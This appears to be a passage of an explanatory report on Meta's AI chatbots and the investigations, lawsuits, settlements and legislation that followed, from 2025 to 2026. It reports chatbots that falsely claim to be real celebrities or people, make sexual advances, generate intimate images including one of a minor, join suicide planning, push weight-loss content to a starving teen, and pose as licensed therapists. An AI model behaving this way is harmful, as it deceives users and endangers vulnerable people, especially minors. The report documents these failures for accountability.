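### Imitations of celebrities

At the end of August, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of characters that used the names and likenesses of stars such as Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. None of the stars had agreed to this, unlike the celebrities behind the licensed voices and the 2023 cast. Over several weeks of testing, the chatbots often insisted they were the real celebrities, routinely made sexual advances and often invited the tester to meet.

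Users had made many of the chatbots, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift. Her chatbots also included a dominatrix and other invented characters. Stone said the product leader had created them for product testing, but they were open to the public, and their counters showed more than 10 million interactions in total. Meta removed them shortly after Reuters began testing them.

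When asked for intimate pictures, the chatbots imitating adult celebrities produced photorealistic images of them in lingerie or in the bath. One imitating a 16-year-old film actor produced a lifelike shirtless picture of him. Stone said that Meta's tools should not have made intimate images of the adults or any pictures of child celebrities, and blamed the lingerie images on a failure to enforce Meta's policies. These images broke fairly strict written rules, but the rules on romance with minors had themselves been permissive, so better enforcement would not have helped there.

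Meta's rules also banned "direct impersonation", but Stone said that celebrity characters were acceptable if they carried a parody label. Meta deleted about a dozen characters, some with the label and some without, just before the story appeared. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, doubted that a label would be enough to make the characters legal under California law, which forbids using someone's name or likeness for commercial advantage. The law makes exceptions for work that is entirely new, but he thought these chatbots simply used the stars' images. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, worried that stalkers might form an attachment to a chatbot that looks and talks like a star and claims to be that star.

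### Common Sense Media's tests

On 28 August, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, published a risk assessment of Meta AI and recommended that nobody under 18 use it. The nonprofit's testers worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab and used accounts set to teenage ages, including 14. They chatted with Meta AI and with characters, including Big sis Billie and a male counterpart called Older bro Zach.

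The group's findings on sexual role-play were more favorable to Meta than the Journal's. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* describes the system as much better at filtering sexual content for teenagers than it had been before Meta's fixes, though it did not always block explicit role-play. The system also missed signs of danger in conversations without explicit language. When a tester posing as a 14-year-old described sexual contact with a teacher, Meta AI asked follow-up questions about her feelings for him and never suggested telling a trusted adult.

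The characters still claimed to be real. They talked about their families and going to school, and one told a tester it had seen her in the hallway. Teenagers' accounts could reach Billie and Zach, which is consistent with the ban that Zuckerberg reportedly approved in late 2024, because Meta had made those two characters itself. But the assessment also lists user-made characters as open to teenagers, which suggests that the ban was incomplete or that Meta had not enforced it everywhere.

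The most serious results concerned self-harm. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told a Senate subcommittee that only about one in five conversations triggered an appropriate crisis response, even when the tester clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm. In some chats the chatbot joined in planning a suicide. It also responded to signs of an eating disorder by recommending weight-loss influencers to a tester posing as a 14-year-old who was barely eating. Its memory feature kept details about extreme weight loss and brought them up in later chats.

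Common Sense Media was not a neutral tester, since it campaigns on these issues and launched a petition against Meta's companions alongside the report. Torney did not say how many conversations the "one in five" was based on, so it is a rough estimate. But The Washington Post reviewed the tests and, he said, independently corroborated many of the results. Meta's objection to the Journal is also weaker here, because a teenager telling a chatbot about wanting to die is not an unusual case and does not take hours of manipulation to produce.

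Torney said the group shared its findings with Meta two business days before publication and heard back only from the crisis communications team. At other AI companies, he said, safety staff typically reply. On 12 September, two weeks after Meta announced its new limits for teenagers, his testers could still get harmful replies about eating disorders.

In November, Common Sense Media (2025) reported on further tests of Meta AI, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All four had recently improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but they consistently failed to recognise other signs of mental illness. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, Meta replied that the group had run the tests before the company introduced "important updates to make AI safer for teens".

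## Investigations, lawsuits and Meta's changes, August 2025 to December 2026

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into Meta's chatbots the day after Reuters published the Content Risk Standards. Within four weeks, Texas, a coalition of 44 attorneys general, a second senator and the Federal Trade Commission had also contacted Meta. None of them is known to have published findings against the company. Meta has since stopped teenagers from using its AI characters, and has agreed to pay states up to about $18 billion in a separate dispute over the design of Facebook and Instagram.

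### Hawley and Markey

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. In a letter to Zuckerberg on 15 August 2025, he said the subcommittee would investigate whether Meta's AI products enabled the exploitation of children and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He demanded every draft and final version of the Standards, a list of the products they governed, safety reviews and incident reports, and the names of the people responsible. Such a letter is a request, but a committee can follow it with a subpoena.

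Meta missed the 19 September deadline. Later that month, it told Business Insider that it had sent a first batch of records after fixing a technical problem, and that more would follow. The contents of that batch are not public. The drafts of the document matter most, because they could show when the romantic examples were added and who approved them, and so whether "erroneous" was a fair description.

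On 27 September 2023, as the first characters launched, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots. In a letter of 8 September 2025, Markey (2025) repeated the request and complained that Meta had ignored it. He had also asked in 2023 whether Meta had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on young users. He wrote that Meta, in its October 2023 reply, did not answer this question but confirmed that it trained its models on teenagers' conversations.

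His new letter asked Meta to commit to ending minors' access and to hand over the Standards. He wanted to know how staff added examples to the document, who approved them, and whether the people who tested the chatbots for bad behaviour had access to it. He also asked whether a chatbot would stop or flag a conversation if a user said they were under 13, Meta's minimum age.

Markey set a deadline of 29 September, but a single senator's letter cannot compel a reply, and none from Meta is publicly known. Meta removed the romantic passages after Reuters asked about them, shortly before publication. Markey's letter incorrectly said that Meta did not revise the Standards until Reuters made them public.

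### Texas, the joint letter and the FTC

Capriel (2025), in *Texas Investigates Meta Over AI Mental Health Services*, reported on 18 August that the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was investigating Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI, a rival chatbot service, over allegations that they mislead people into thinking their chatbots are mental health tools. Paxton sent both companies civil investigative demands, which compel them to produce documents or answers before any lawsuit.

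Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton said that chatbots have impersonated licensed professionals, invented qualifications and claimed to offer private counselling. The companies' terms of service allow them to log conversations and use them for targeted advertising and to develop their algorithms. Paxton wanted to find out whether these practices broke Texas laws against making fraudulent claims, misrepresenting privacy and concealing how a company uses data.

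Paxton's theory concerns deceptive marketing and data, and it could succeed or fail regardless of what Hawley finds. A chatbot that never flirts with anyone could still break these laws by telling an adult that it is a licensed therapist and that the conversation is confidential, while one that engages a child in romantic role-play might make no such claim. Paxton therefore needs to show what the chatbots or Meta told users, but he does not need to prove who approved the Standards.

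Meta said in its defence that it labels its AIs clearly, tells users that the replies do not come from people, and designs its models to refer users to qualified professionals when appropriate. Such a label had not protected Wongbandue. Zuckerberg had also encouraged people to think of chatbots as therapists, and Markey quoted his remark on a podcast in spring 2025 that everyone without a therapist "will have an AI". That remark was a prediction about the technology, though, and much weaker evidence of deception than a character with an invented licence number would be.

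On 25 August, attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions wrote to the heads of Meta and several other AI companies. They singled out Meta, saying its policies offered "an instructive opportunity" to express their concerns, according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*. They argued that conduct that would be illegal for a human is not excusable just because a machine does it. They did not demand documents or start a case, but they warned the companies that the states might sue.

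On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, issued orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. Such orders require companies to answer questions for a study of an industry and do not accuse them of anything.

The FTC asked how each company makes money from users' engagement, how it develops and approves characters, how it tests for harm before and after release, and how it enforces its age limits. It also asked what the companies tell users and parents about the risks, and what they do with personal information from the chats. The questions about engagement and approval matter most for Meta because of how it trained its characters and what the Standards allowed.

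The FTC does not appear to have published a report from the study as of December 2026. That is a normal pace for the agency, which sent 6(b) orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report on them in September 2024.

### Meta's changes for teenagers

Meta announced its first changes, a set of interim rules, on 29 August 2025, while these letters were arriving. It said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers or have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them, and to point teenagers to expert help instead. Meta also limited teenagers to a selection of characters meant for education and creativity.

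In late September, Business Insider obtained the revised guidelines for the contractors who test Meta's chatbots. The guidelines prohibited romantic role-play if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. The rule against playing a minor covered adults' chats with characters presented as underage, which The Wall Street Journal had tested. Chatbots could still discuss child abuse to inform users, for instance by explaining what grooming is.

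This change to the written rules reversed the Standards' permission for romance with minors. It is weaker evidence of how the chatbots behaved afterward, because the Journal's tests had shown them breaking the rules Meta had at the time.

Meta announced in October that parents would be able to block particular AI characters or turn off private chats with all of them, though not with Meta AI. Parents would also get "insights" into the topics their children discussed, though Meta gave few details about these, according to Quartz's *Instagram will let parents block their kids from talking to 'AI characters'*. Meta said its AIs should not give teenagers answers that would feel out of place in a PG-13 film, the American rating that cautions parents of children under 13. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), Meta warned that its moderation systems "are not the same as a movie ratings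 board".

On 23 January 2026, with the controls for characters still unreleased, Meta added a notice to the same post saying that it was building a new version of its AI characters and was "temporarily pausing teens' access to existing AI characters globally". The pause would begin in the coming weeks and last until the new version was ready. It applied to anyone who had given a teenager's date of birth, and to people who said they were adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers. Teenagers could still use Meta AI. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* that adults kept their access to the characters.

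Meta presented the pause as product development. It came days before a New Mexico trial over child safety on Meta's platforms, and Meta's lawyers had been trying to keep testimony about the chatbots out of that trial, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026), which credits Wired. The timing makes a legal motive plausible but doesn't prove one. If Meta had only wanted to improve the characters, it could have left the old ones running for teens in the meantime, as it did for adults.

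As of December 2026, there is no public sign that teenagers have regained access. Meta has given no date, but has said that the new version must be ready first and that parental controls will apply to it.

The safety features Meta has added since then concern its AI assistant, Meta AI. In April 2026 Meta began showing parents the topics their teenagers raised with Meta AI in apps other than the assistant's own. In July it began alerting parents when teenagers discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). On 5 October it extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Parents can see a week's topics in that app but not the conversations, and can switch a teenager from the default "13+" setting to a stricter one, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026).

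These features matter because teenagers can still use Meta AI, which had failed the Journal's tests along with the characters. If a conversation started with homework and turned romantic, a parent would learn little about it from a list of topics unless Meta's software detected the change and reported it.

### The New Mexico case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of exposing children to sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram and of misleading the public about their safety. The suit was not originally about AI characters, but it gave the state access to Meta's internal messages. Some of these became public in a January 2026 court filing, and Reuters reported on them.

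The messages showed that senior safety staff had objected. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think creating romantic characters under 18 for adults was advisable or defensible. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, questioned whether the company wanted its products to be known for sexual interactions with teenagers, and expected a public backlash.

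According to an employee's message from February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he also asked for fewer restrictions than staff had proposed and for "racier" conversations for adults. In March, one employee told another that staff had pushed hard for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

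Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages quoted in the filing. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of picking documents selectively and said they showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots from younger users. His response is fair about the February message, but it does not address the one about parental controls. Meta announced those controls in October 2025, about 19 months after its employees discussed the refusal.

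The messages also make it less likely that the romantic passages in the Standards were a drafting accident. They show that in early 2024 executives were still discussing whether to allow chatbot romance with minors, and that staff were working on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. They do not show that any of these executives read or approved the passages that Reuters later published. The messages are consistent with what unnamed sources had told the Journal about Zuckerberg's impatience with safety limits, and are better evidence because people wrote them at the time and not for a reporter.

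In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and set civil penalties of $375 million. The chatbots probably had little to do with the verdict. The state had sued seven months before AI Studio opened, its main claims concerned adults who preyed on children and what Meta said about safety, and Meta had tried to exclude the chatbot testimony. The messages are useful evidence of Meta's decisions, but the verdict should not be read as a ruling on AI characters. The same is true of the further child protections that Torrez says his state won at trial. In August he complained that the national settlement had left them out, according to *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026).

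### The August 2026 settlements

That settlement came on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, California, and ended a federal case that 33 states had brought in 2023. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas announced a separate agreement worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the multistate agreement the same day. Meta denied the allegations, and the judgment is not an admission of liability.

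About $5.3 billion of the combined total depends on Meta's competitors adopting similar limits and making their own payments. The $17.1 billion headline figure also includes about $459 million for claims over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, as ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* explains. Meta will pay in annual instalments over ten years.

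According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026), the states had accused Meta of designing its platforms to be addictive, knowingly exposing young users to serious mental health harms and misleading the public about safety. The claims Kwame Raoul listed do not include chatbots, even though he had helped lead the August 2025 letter about them.

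AI characters are also absent from the terms in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, a block from midnight to 6 am, muted notifications during school hours and hidden like counts. They need a parent's permission to turn off the time limit. The terms don't require Meta to keep AI characters away from minors, so Meta could apparently end its pause without breaching them.

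Three of the terms could affect chatbots indirectly. One requires Meta to keep its 13+ content settings for teenagers. Since October 2025, Meta has said that its AIs follow a similar standard, but it is unclear from Meta's summary whether the requirement covers what an AI writes.

The second is an exemption for direct messages, which do not count towards the time limit or the night-time block. Meta says this lets teenagers stay in touch with friends and family. But Meta put its AI characters in the same inbox as direct messages. If it treats a chat with a character as a direct message, a teenager who had used up two hours of scrolling could keep talking to a chatbot after midnight. This would matter for characters only if Meta let teenagers use them again, but it could already matter for Meta AI.

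The rules on age matter most in practice, because the pause depends on Meta knowing who is a teenager. Under the agreement, Meta's own age-detection methods may misclassify as adults no more than 7% of users aged 13 to 15 and 14% of those aged 16 and 17 in the first year. In the second year the limits fall to 5% and 10%, ComplexDiscovery reports. These figures exclude teenagers who deliberately evade the checks. Even if Meta meets the second-year limits, it could treat one in ten users aged 16 and 17 as adults, who can still use the characters.

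It is less certain whether the states gave up the right to sue over chatbots. ComplexDiscovery describes one release in detail, which covers children's privacy claims over data that Meta uses only to find users under 13 and has little to do with romantic role-play. The agreement also does not affect claims by individuals, schools and local governments. A broader release of consumer protection claims about Facebook and Instagram could cover the chatbots on those platforms, depending on its wording, but the officials who signed the agreement have not described it that way.

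On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). His comment suggests he did not believe the settlement had resolved the chatbot issue.

The Texas agreement is harder to assess. It resolves allegations that Meta made its platforms addictive to minors, let in children under 13 and failed to protect young people from harmful content and predators, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Meta to pay Texas over $1 billion, overhaul teen features*. That list does not include Paxton's inquiry into mental health claims, and Klibanoff's *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case* (2026) does not mention it either.

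This suggests that the inquiry remains open but doesn't prove it. Texas had never joined the federal case or sued Meta itself over these allegations, so there is no complaint to show what it gave up. The answer depends on the text of the agreement, which Paxton's office had not published as of 29 August, according to ComplexDiscovery. As far as is publicly known, Paxton has not announced a lawsuit against Meta over AI Studio or an end to the inquiry.

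### The GUARD Act

On 28 October 2025, about ten weeks after Hawley opened his inquiry, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify users' ages, and make it a crime to offer minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct from them.

The bill goes further than the New York and Maine laws on disclosure, the issue that troubled Wongbandue's family. A chatbot would have to disclose that it is not human at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes after that, and its makers would have to program it not to claim to be human when a user asks. Big sis Billie's reply when Wongbandue repeatedly asked if it was real would have broken that second rule. Both rules apply to chatbots generally, so they would protect adults as well as minors.

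The bill does not appear to have become law as of December 2026. Two months after the August settlement, nearly every state attorney general was still urging Congress to pass stronger online protections for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.
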